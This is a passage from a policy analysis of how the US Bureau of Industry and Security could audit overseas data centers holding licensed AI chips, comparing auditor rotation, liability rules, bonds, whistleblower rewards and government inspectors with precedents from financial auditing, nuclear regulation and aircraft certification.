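A smaller study compared clients' accounts in the two years before and after each of 171 mandatory partner changes (described in CPA Practice Advisor, 2020). It also found no decline during a partner's term and no clear improvement afterward, but there was some evidence that material misstatements were more common in the first year or years under the new partner. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite work by Henry Laurion and colleagues, who found that companies discovered more errors in past accounts after a partner change. Both findings can be true, because a new partner may catch old mistakes while missing new ones.

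Neither result is strong evidence about firm rotation, which is a bigger change. In their 2017 working paper, Gipper and colleagues found that changes of audit firm disrupted audits more than mandatory partner changes did, and were more likely to affect quality. But companies had chosen most of those changes, sometimes because of trouble with the auditor, so the comparison may make firm rotation look worse than it is.

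Italy is the best place to study mandatory rotation, because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Under the old rules, a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. In 2016, Mara Cameran and two colleagues reported that clients' accounting was more cautious in the last three of those nine years than in the first six. This fits the incentive argument, since an auditor in its final term has no reappointment to win, but it could also be because auditors get better as they learn about a client.

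Another study led by Cameran, published in 2015, suggests that learning is a large part of the explanation. The quality of Italian companies' audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a mandatory change of auditor than later in the auditor's term. New firms worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year and charged about 16 percent less. They more than recovered the discount through higher fees in later years, a pricing pattern that gives an auditor a reason to keep its client.

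Spain limited auditors to nine years with a client but repealed the rule in 1995, before it took full effect. Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues compared audits of financially distressed companies from 1991 to 1994, when the rule was in force, with audits from 1995 to 2000. Auditors were no more likely under the rule to warn that a company might not survive. Most of them were still years from the limit, so the result suggests only that a distant deadline didn't change their behavior.

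More recent European evidence points toward rotating individual auditors rather than audit firms. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite a 2020 study by Josep Garcia-Blandon and colleagues, which found better audits where the firm had served longer but worse ones where the individual auditor had. The first result may not mean that long service improves audits, because stable, well-run companies may keep their auditors longer. But it doesn't support the EU's ten-year limit on audit firms.

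Gujarat's pollution audits are a more discouraging precedent for BIS. Under the old system, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years, but plants chose and paid their auditors, nobody checked the work, and false reports were still common. Reporting might have been even worse without the limit, but BIS couldn't reasonably set a much shorter one for data centers.

### Rotation among a handful of firms

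Rotation works only if enough firms can audit the site. If there are only two, and each must leave after three years and stay away for four, neither may audit the site in the seventh year. With three firms the schedule works, but each one returns after six years away. In the running example, a guaranteed return for another three years would be worth about $0.5 million today, which would restore more than a third of the incentive that the three-year limit removed.

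Large companies already have trouble finding independent financial auditors. In June 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that the chairman and an audit committee member of one company had told him independence rules left it with no choice of auditor (Ho 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). Few firms can audit a big multinational, and some of them have disqualified themselves by selling it other services. Rotation has not solved the problem in Europe either. ECMI's *A decade of EU audit reform* reports that ten years after the reform, which was meant to promote competition, there were fewer auditors and audit firms, and a few large firms still dominated the market.

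A small group of firms may also go easy on one another, even without an agreement, because each would know that the firm it criticizes today will inherit one of its own clients in a few years. A successor could get a barred customer removed quietly, or treat a gap in the old records as a difference of method. If successors kept half of what they found to themselves, the chance of exposure would drop from 20 percent to 10 percent, and the loss needed for deterrence would double to about $12 million.

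Each new auditor also has a lot to learn. Alvarez & Marsal describe KAUST and G42 as complementary models, with KAUST relying on committees and existing university procedures and G42 on a common platform and automated controls. An auditor who knows one would probably still need time to learn the other. The firm also recommends publishing a list of the evidence that every operator must produce, which would make it easier for a new auditor to take over a site.

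Suppose an experienced auditor has a 30 percent chance of discovering a barred customer in a given year, but a new one has only a 20 percent chance in its first year. Changing auditors every three years would lower the average to about 27 percent. For barred customers to be reported as often as before, rotation would have to raise the share of discoveries that auditors are willing to report, say from 80 percent to 90. An operator that knew new auditors were less likely to discover violations could also time one for an auditor's first year.

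Cost is a smaller problem. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite an estimate that rotating firms raises audit costs by 15 to 25 percent. The location checks and full audits costed earlier come to $36.4 million a year per million chips, so rotation would add roughly $5.5 million to $9.1 million. For $7.3 million, BIS could instead have a second team repeat a fifth of the work every year. The second team would expose an omission within months, while a successor auditor might arrive three years later, after the operator had overwritten the logs or moved the chips.

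If BIS did want to rotate audit firms, it should fix the term and not just cap it, because under a cap the operator can still threaten to drop the auditor early. If the license gave each auditor a single three-year term, with the fees set aside in advance and no dismissal without BIS's consent, the auditor would lose nothing on that contract by writing an unfavorable report. The firm might still hope for consulting work or a later return as auditor, so the license would have to restrict both.

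### Rotating inspectors within one firm

BIS could instead let the firm stay but require it to rotate its inspectors between sites, as the US nuclear regulator does with the inspectors it stations at power plants. Rotating them directly addresses the familiarity threat and limits what any one inspector can gain from pleasing the operator. The firm keeps its files and its knowledge of the site. But it also keeps its $2.7 million interest in the contract, so a manager who wanted to protect the client could choose an agreeable replacement.

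The EU requires audit firms to rotate senior staff one person at a time, so that somebody always knows the client. US firms do something similar when the next lead partner shadows the current one, a practice Gipper and colleagues also observed. At a data center, some overlap would be sensible while a new inspector learns the network. But it would be a mistake to rely on overlap when deciding who controls a customer, because the new inspector would pick up the predecessor's conclusions along with the facts. The new inspector could review the riskiest customers' ownership records before seeing what the predecessor decided.

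A specialist firm may have too few inspectors to rotate. US rules exempt an accounting firm from rotation if it has fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners, provided that the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. BIS could exempt small firms on similar terms and recheck their sites itself.

Unscheduled changes deserve more attention than scheduled ones. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied 3,973 partner changes within the six largest US firms in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*. They linked early departures to serious problems such as corrected accounts and bad inspection results, but the link disappeared when the departure had an ordinary explanation, such as retirement. A firm may remove an inspector early for doing poor work or for being too strict, as Andersen did with Carl Bass at Enron. BIS could require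 the firm to report every early change, and could interview the inspector who left.

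## Making auditors liable for violations they miss

Liability raises what an auditor loses if someone discovers it kept quiet about a violation, whereas outside selection and rotation reduce what it gains by keeping quiet. Of these remedies, liability seems to require the least work from BIS, which would only have to act when something went wrong. But a large fine deters little if omissions are rarely discovered or the audit firm can't pay, and a badly drafted rule could give auditors a new reason to hide their mistakes.

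### What an auditor could be liable for

The narrowest rule punishes only statements the auditor knows are false, such as reporting that no customer is under Chinese control when it knows that one is. BIS would have to prove what the auditor knew. The rule also gives a reluctant auditor a reason not to check records, since it can't knowingly misreport what it hasn't seen. Extending the rule to reckless statements would partly fix this.

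Under a negligence rule, the auditor pays if it missed a violation that a reasonably careful firm would have found. BIS wouldn't have to prove intent, but somebody has to decide what a careful firm does, and data-center audits are too new to have a settled practice. Violations also look more obvious after someone has found them, so a court could judge the auditor too harshly.

Strict liability makes the auditor pay for any violation it missed, however careful it was. BIS would no longer need to work out whether the auditor was lenient or deceived, and the auditor would have a financial reason to improve its methods. Suppose one site in five has a barred customer, a careful auditor has a 30 percent chance of finding it, and half of all missed violations later come to light. With a $5.3 million penalty, the auditor would expect to lose about $370,000 a year per site, most of the $500,000 profit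 in the running example. Doubling its chance of finding the customer would cut the expected loss to about $210,000, so the auditor would gain by spending up to $160,000 a year on better work. But auditors often depend on records that the operator controls, so some of the penalties would be for violations the operator hid.

BIS could also withdraw the auditor's accreditation, or make sure in advance that there is money to pay a penalty:

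| Rule | When the auditor loses money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | It knew the report was false | Rewards not looking |
| Negligence | It took less care than a competent firm | Needs an agreed standard of care |
| Strict liability | It missed any violation | Punishes careful auditors too |
| Loss of accreditation | BIS withdraws permission to audit | Few firms could take over |
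| Forfeitable bond | It breaks the terms of the bond | Ties up the firm's money |
| Compulsory insurance | Its premium rises after a claim | Rarely covers deliberate silence |

### Who could sue

When a financial audit fails, investors and lenders lose money and sue, as Wirecard's shareholders have sued EY. A missed diversion harms the US government, which normally has no contract with the auditor. The operator does have a contract, but it caused the violation, and US courts often refuse to let a company recover from its auditor for its own management's fraud. Lenders might have a claim if BIS revoked the operator's approval and the operator defaulted on their loans, but only if they had seen the audit report and relied on it.

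A court would also struggle to estimate the harm in dollars. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 chips for six months at $2 per chip-hour, it would pay about $9 million, but that figure wouldn't measure what the computing was worth to the Chinese military.

Congress could set a fixed penalty. Alternatively, BIS could require, as a license condition, that the auditor sign an agreement directly with the US government. In it, the auditor could agree to pay a set sum for missed violations, accept the authority of US courts and appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because US courts don't enforce contract terms that are purely penalties.

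Alvarez & Marsal wants the next set of export rules to specify how manufacturers, operators, outside overseers, host states and others share liability, partly so that investors can price the risk. The firm doesn't propose a split. Any liability for the auditor should add to the operator's without reducing it, because otherwise the operator would benefit from having an auditor to blame.

### What US law already covers

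The export regulations ban false or misleading statements to BIS, including those that reach it through someone else. An auditor that gives an operator a false report to pass on can therefore break the law without contacting BIS. The regulations also forbid aiding another person's violation, which should cover an auditor that knowingly helps an operator hide a barred customer.

An auditor that simply does poor work is much harder to hold liable. "We found no evidence of Chinese control" is true even if the auditor barely searched. BIS can often impose civil penalties without proving intent, so it might try to penalize an honest but mistaken report. The auditor could reply that an opinion isn't a false statement.

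The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum civil penalty of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. It isn't obvious what would count as the "transaction" for an auditor. If an auditor lied about 1,000 chips worth $50 million, the maximum civil penalty would be $100 million based on the value of the chips, but only $2 million based on a $1 million audit contract.

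BIS does penalize foreign companies. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026), congressional testimony by the bureau's enforcement chief, cites a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management, which failed to prevent transfers to companies on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the same case, referring to Exyte as a European company without naming it, and warns that enforcement now extends to freight forwarders, banks and data-center operators. None of the AI-chip cases it summarizes involves an auditor.

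A small foreign auditor with no US assets might ignore a fine, but a denial order would be harder to ignore. It bars a firm from taking part in any transaction under the export regulations, and bars everyone else from dealing with the firm in such transactions. BIS can issue a temporary order for 180 days without first hearing from the firm. After certain criminal convictions, including for false statements to the government, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years. Losing export privileges would probably put a firm that specializes in auditing licensed chips out of business.

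The False Claims Act is of limited use here, despite its heavy penalties. It lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. It covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies. But it mainly concerns claims for government money or property, and an operator that buys chips with its own money isn't claiming either. The defense contractor MORSECORP was in a different position because the Pentagon was paying it. The act also covers using false records to avoid paying the government, but a fine that BIS has not yet imposed probably doesn't count as a debt.

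The False Claims Act might apply if a common fund paid the auditors. In *Wisconsin Bell v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court let a suit under the act go ahead over a telecommunications subsidy that private carriers finance, because more than $100 million of the money had come from the Treasury. If the US government put some of the money into an audit fund, an auditor that billed the fund for a sham inspection could face a similar suit. A judgment against a foreign firm could be collected only if the firm had assets that a US court could reach.

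### Bills to raise the penalties

Peters told Congress that the current fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and noted that the maximum for illegal arms exports is about $1.2 million per violation. A bill by Representative Keith Self would match that figure and raise the alternative maximum from twice to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025), and a senator introduced the same increase in June (BillTrack50, *US S4883*, 2026).

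The House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 44 to 0 to extend the government's time limit for bringing an export case from the current five years to ten, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Congress doubled the limit for sanctions cases in 2024 but did not change it for export cases, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) pointed out. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

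For auditors, the longer time limit on penalties could matter more than the higher flat fine. If half of the 5 percent chance of exposure comes after the fifth year, a five-year limit leaves only a 2.5 percent chance of exposure in time for a penalty, and the loss needed to deter silence doubles to about $107 million. A $1.2 million fine would be far too small under either limit. A fine of four times the transaction value would make a big difference only if the law based that value on the chips, not the audit fee.

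### A smaller fine that the firm can pay

In the running example, if re-inspection raises the chance of exposure from 5 to 50 percent, the loss needed to deter an auditor from staying silent falls from about $53 million to about $5 million. In theory, a tenfold increase in the chance of detection deters as well as a tenfold increase in the fine.

Raising damages beyond what an audit firm can pay doesn't add deterrence. A specialist firm with $6 million in assets and no other clients loses at most $6 million, whether a court orders it to pay $53 million or $500 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the firm's expected loss from staying silent about a violation is $300,000, while reporting it would lose the firm its $2.7 million contract. Silence becomes the worse choice only if the chance of exposure exceeds about 45 percent. A large consulting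 company could create the same problem on purpose by auditing through a small subsidiary, so BIS should require the parent company to guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

To get close to a 50 percent chance of exposing an omission, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the work every year, which would give it a 49 percent chance of covering a given omission at least once in three years. The true chance of exposure would be lower, because some violations end before the three years are up and the second team would miss others. With back-checks at this rate, the penalty might therefore have to be somewhat above $5 million, but still far below $53 million.

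A bond guarantees that the auditor has the money to pay a penalty. Importers already post bonds with US customs to cover duties they might fail to pay, and an auditor could deposit money that it would forfeit for hiding a violation. If tying up the money cost 5 percent a year, a $53 million bond would cost $2.7 million annually, more than five times the profit from the contract. A $5.3 million bond would cost about $270,000. The audit fee would have to rise to cover the cost of the bond, but an operator with 35,000 chips could easily afford it. Someone outside BIS's licensing office should decide when the auditor forfeits the bond, so that officials can't use the threat of forfeiture to discourage unwelcome reports.

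Compulsory insurance is a worse fit. It would ensure there was money to cover honest mistakes, and an insurer might refuse to cover a careless audit firm. But liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a firm that hid a violation would have to pay the damages itself, if it could. Because there are so few data-center audits, insurers would also have little data for charging bad auditors higher premiums than good ones.

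Losing accreditation deprives a firm of future income, so it penalizes even a firm with no money and is a useful addition to a bond. Because so few firms are qualified, BIS should also be able to suspend an individual inspector or bar a firm from a single site.

### Germany's higher liability caps

Before Wirecard collapsed, German law capped what an auditor owed for a negligent audit of a listed company at €4 million, even if the negligence was gross. The 2021 reform raised the cap to €16 million for ordinary negligence and abolished it for gross negligence. Liability for deliberate breaches was already uncapped.

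The new €16 million cap is less than 1 percent of the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard, so the removal of the cap for gross negligence is the more important change. Auditors now have a strong reason to avoid extreme carelessness, and an ordinary mistake is unlikely to bankrupt a large firm. It is hard to tell whether audits improved as a result, because the same law also changed several other rules.

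The reform also left who can sue mostly unchanged. The auditor owes its statutory duty to the audited company and its affiliates, so outside investors need another legal basis for their claims. BIS would face the same problem if it raised an export auditor's liability without giving itself the right to collect.

### When the rating agencies refused to be liable

In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ended an exemption for credit rating agencies. Until then, a bond issuer could quote a rating in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before a public sale, without making the agency legally responsible for it. After that, the issuer needed the agency's consent to quote a rating. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that a consenting agency would be liable as an expert for material misstatements or omissions relating to its rating.

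The agencies refused to consent, which was a serious problem for securities built from pools of loans because SEC rules required issuers to disclose the rating if the sale depended on it. Ford's finance arm had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

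The SEC gave way on July 22, the day the change took effect. Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that SEC staff would let issuers leave ratings out of these documents for six months. Ford then went ahead with its sale. The agencies were still refusing in November, and the SEC extended the relief "pending further notice" in *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). Congress's liability rule remained law, but the agencies could avoid it by keeping their ratings out of the documents.

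The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just passed. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022), ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw the relief, which was still in place more than 11 years later.

BIS could end up in a similar position. If only three firms could audit licensed data centers and all three refused to accept liability, BIS would have to waive the liability, waive the audits, or stop the operators from using chips they had already bought. It should therefore get auditors to agree to the liability terms before it approves any shipments.

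Export auditors would have less reason to refuse liability, though. The rating agencies could keep selling ratings without accepting the new liability, whereas an auditor that refused BIS's terms would lose the work. Higher fees might also persuade auditors to accept. The agencies' refusal is good evidence that a few firms can defeat a liability rule if the regulator needs them more than they need it, but it doesn't show that auditors would refuse a capped penalty and a higher fee.

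### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Rating agencies that stay in the market may protect themselves by being too harsh, since they risk lawsuits and penalties if they rate a bond too high before it defaults but are rarely sued for rating one too low. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested this with 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. The act made it easier for investors to sue over ratings and for the SEC to punish inaccurate ones.

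After the act passed, the odds that a bond had a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high as before, after allowing for the issuer's finances and other factors. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Dimitrov and colleagues define a false warning as a rating below investment grade on a bond that doesn't default within a year. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by an average of 1.02 percent before the act and 0.65 percent after it. Their reaction to upgrades didn't change.

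The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more to lose, which supports the explanation that the two agencies were protecting their reputations.

The evidence is weaker than the odds suggest. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after adjusting for companies' improved finances, so it depends on how well the model makes that adjustment. Because defaults are rare, most low ratings count as false warnings even if they were reasonable. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could not detect fewer missed defaults, the main benefit one would hope for.

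It also excluded the mortgage securities whose inflated ratings had prompted the reform. Still, investors' weaker reactions to downgrades are a fairly direct sign that the downgrades carried less information. The agencies' caution may also have hurt other companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found that companies with low ratings cut borrowing and investment after the act compared with similar unrated companies.

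### Auditors who flag everything

An export auditor that fears a penalty only for missed violations could also flag too many customers. Suppose an operator has 100 customers, two of which are under Chinese control. A good auditor might flag those two and four others, while a frightened one might flag those two and 38 others. If each case takes a BIS analyst a week, the longer report creates 40 weeks of work and is hardly more useful than the full customer list. The 38 innocent customers might also lose access to computing while they wait.

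BIS could reduce this by requiring auditors to rank their concerns and give evidence for each. It could also judge their accuracy in both directions, as Gujarat's accuracy bonus did, so that an auditor would lose money by raising too many false alarms as well as by missing violations.

### Letting auditors correct their mistakes

Liability can also make an auditor reluctant to report a violation it missed earlier. An auditor might sign a clean report one year and discover the next that a barred customer was there all along. Under strict liability with a $5.3 million penalty, reporting the customer would cost the auditor that penalty and probably the $2.7 million contract, or about $8 million in total. Staying silent, with a 50 percent chance of exposure, would cost $2.7 million on average. The penalty would therefore make silence cheaper, even though it was meant to encourage reporting. Insurance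 could make this worse, because insurers often forbid policyholders to admit fault without permission.

The remedy is to penalize an auditor much more for a mistake it hides than for one it corrects. If BIS waived the penalty for prompt correction and charged $10 million for concealment, reporting a mistake would cost the auditor its $2.7 million contract, while staying silent would cost it $5 million on average. BIS already treats voluntary disclosure by exporters as a reason to reduce a penalty.

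The waiver would need a deadline, perhaps ten days after the auditor discovers the violation, and it should end once BIS or a back-checker finds the violation. Otherwise an auditor could keep quiet until it heard that a second team was coming. If an auditor lied in its earlier report, its penalty should be reduced but not waived, because without any reduction it would have no reason to come forward. The license should also stop the operator from suing over the disclosure or withholding the fee.

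An inspector may want to report a violation that the audit firm wants to hide. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. On a penalty like the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, the award would be $25 million to $76 million. Whistleblowers would not have to be U.S. citizens to qualify.

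The bill generally excludes employees of firms that audit the violator's compliance. This is sensible up to a point, since an inspector shouldn't be able to leave a finding out of the audit report and sell it to the government later. There are exceptions, including one for employees who have told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer and then waited 120 days, but an operator could move a lot of chips in that time. For export audits, a wait of a few days would be long enough to show that the firm was withholding the finding.

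The bill would also ban employers from punishing whistleblowers, even those who don't qualify for an award. An inspector fired for whistleblowing could sue in a US court for reinstatement and double back pay. That might deter a US audit firm from retaliating, but it would do little for an inspector in the Gulf whose employer has no US business and whose residence permit depends on the job.

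## Government-employed inspectors

BIS could avoid the conflict of interest that audit fees create by sending its own staff to check data centers. Officials have no contract with the operator to lose, and they can use intelligence that private auditors can't see. But BIS has too few officials to audit every licensed site. US officials have also been lenient with nuclear plants and aircraft makers, even though those companies couldn't hire or fire them.

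### What US officials can check now

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check. Its analysts study shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports to find risky shipments. An export control officer, usually a BIS employee stationed at a US embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer. BIS rates the result favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer couldn't complete the check, unverified.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and export control officers made about 88 percent of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The usual figure of about 1,500 checks a year is slightly out of date. BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each averaged roughly 135 visits that year, or about one every two working days. At that pace, an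 officer can confirm that a machine is where it should be but can't trace who owns a data center's customers.

BIS used to have one officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* calls central to AI chip smuggling. It has added staff overseas since mid-2025, so it may now have more officers there.

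The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress in July 2026 for a much larger enforcement staff. The table combines figures from Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, with the bureau-wide totals in Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's whole budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
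| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

A Senate spending bill would grant most of the increase, giving the bureau $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

Officials can also visit data centers in the validated end user program. They can do so before approval, if the committee that approves operators decides it needs to see the site, or afterward to review records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule doesn't expressly let them open servers or read network logs, but the agency could make that access a condition of an individual approval.

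### Checks that nobody finished

BIS has had trouble managing even its present number of checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open in its records, including 23 that officers had never carried out, and managers learned about the backlog from the inspector general. In 13 other cases, BIS had an unsatisfactory result but didn't put the Chinese company on its internal watch list.

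A companion report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. Of 676 checks, the bureau rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The inspector general reviewed the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the system where supervisors decide the rating. For seven, staff couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's trip report.

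None of these failures involved fees. The inspector general blames old software, missing procedures and weak supervision, and more money could fix all three. But a supervisor who approves a "favorable" rating without seeing the evidence isn't much of a check on a careless or friendly officer.

### Why use officials at all

A government inspector's salary doesn't depend on whether the operator likes the report, so the inspector has no financial reason to withhold findings unless they hope to work for the operator later.

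Access to intelligence is probably the bigger advantage. A US agency may know that a Singapore trading company is a front for a Chinese military supplier, but be unable to tell a private auditor without exposing its source. An official with a security clearance could arrive at the data center already knowing which customer to look at. This matters most for ownership and remote use, where the operator's records are least likely to reveal the truth.

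Officials also have legal powers that private firms lack, but mainly inside the United States. BIS agents detained 705 shipments and seized 232 in fiscal year 2025. Abroad, export control officers can't force entry. Their power comes from BIS's ability to stop the next shipment of chips, which BIS could use just as well after a private auditor's report.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

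The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two full-time inspectors at each US nuclear power plant, for seven years at most. NRC rules require the plant to give them an office and the same freedom of movement as its own employees, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Plant owners cover most of the NRC's budget through fees, but they can't choose the inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report.

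Even so, the NRC missed one of the worst safety problems in the industry's history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimeter thick still held in the coolant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the damage but had incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant. The plant's owner had also misled the NRC and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

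NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs was a large part of the reason. The officials who made that decision did not depend on the owner for fees, but they were still reluctant to impose an expensive shutdown without proof. BIS might be just as reluctant to idle a data center worth billions of dollars.

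A resident inspector would help keep track of chips, since it is hard to remove racks of servers unnoticed from a building where an inspector works every day. But an inspector sitting next to a server can't see who is renting it remotely. Residents would also be expensive. Kessler's enforcement request works out at about $450,000 per position, so two residents at each of 140 sites would cost $126 million a year. That is only $126 per chip if the sites hold a million chips in total, but the 280 inspectors would be more than four times the 65 overseas officials that BIS has asked for. Stationing 20 inspectors at the ten largest sites would be more realistic.

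The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The draft would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so the evaluators could face some of the same pressures as BIS.

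### What the FAA left to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do much of its certification work. Under its delegation program, Boeing employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part itself, and air travel became very safe under this system.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

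The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation showed that Boeing's representatives were in an awkward position. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Several representatives knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA. An auditor paid by the operator faces a similar problem, except that Boeing's representatives had their whole salary at stake and not just one client's fees.

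The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers on other safety questions. A stricter ban on delegation wouldn't have solved that. The international panel thought delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely enough involved.

BIS would need its own experts even if private firms did most of the audits, because officials who don't understand a data center's network can't tell which part of an audit to repeat. Those experts would also need to visit the data centers. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024, the head of the FAA told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on paperwork audits.

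### When Gujarat doubled its inspections

The researchers who tested independently paid pollution auditors in Gujarat also tested the effect of more frequent visits by the state's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes their experiment with the Pollution Control Board and 960 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants to receive enough extra inspections to reach the minimum number the rules already required.

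The chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and also to be cited for breaking pollution limits. But the board was no more likely to catch extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution didn't fall significantly.

Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the board's inspectors already had a good idea which plants were extreme polluters. When they could choose, they inspected those plants, which were also the ones the board was prepared to punish. The extra visits went to randomly chosen plants and mostly turned up smaller violations. The researchers estimate that an average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much, in penalties and cleanup, as an ordinary one.

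The result is a reason not to judge BIS by its number of checks, but it doesn't show that random visits to data centers would be a waste. Inspectors can spot a very dirty factory by its smoke and angry neighbors, but a data center that serves a barred customer looks like any other from the outside. BIS officials probably know much less about where the worst violations are than Gujarat's inspectors did, so they would have more to learn from random visits.

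### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to work out who should audit advanced AI. It divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only supervise the auditors. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials and the plant's own staff both collect evidence, but only officials judge it.

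Stein and colleagues found that governments were more involved in more "critical" audits. They call an audit critical when the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the auditor needs sensitive information, and verifying the company's claims is expensive. They recommend public or publicly appointed auditors in such cases. They would let a company choose its auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardized. If an audit isn't critical, they would give it to whoever can do it most efficiently, which usually means private firms when there are many companies to audit.

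These criteria suggest dividing a data-center audit by task. Matching serial numbers to machines is easy to standardize, so a private firm could do it. Deciding whether a customer is secretly under Chinese control requires sensitive information, and the decision is hard to verify, so officials should at least judge the evidence. Stein and colleagues themselves would leave security audits of AI companies mostly to private firms under public oversight, because such audits are already well established elsewhere.

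They acknowledge that their evidence shows how governments divide the work but not which division works best. They rank nine cases on rough measures, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern about an industry. Aviation is at the public end of their ranking, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Formal responsibility can therefore be a misleading guide to who checks what.

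### Would host states let them in?

A foreign government may not want US officials inspecting a data center it considers a national asset. BIS already depends on cooperation for end-use checks. Its staff notify the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, and arrange the date through the US embassy. An operator with something to hide therefore gets advance warning, which NRC inspectors do not have to give.

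China is the hardest case, and the threat of losing imports seems to have worked there. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would begin restricting a company if a government blocked a check on it for 60 days, and that it could add the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. The inspector general's figures show 62 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the next year. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in that period, so the policy can't explain the whole increase.

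Gulf states want American chips so much that they would probably accept inspectors. Unannounced visits are harder to negotiate. BIS could ask for a standing agreement that lets named officials enter at any time and allows a host-state official to accompany but not delay them.

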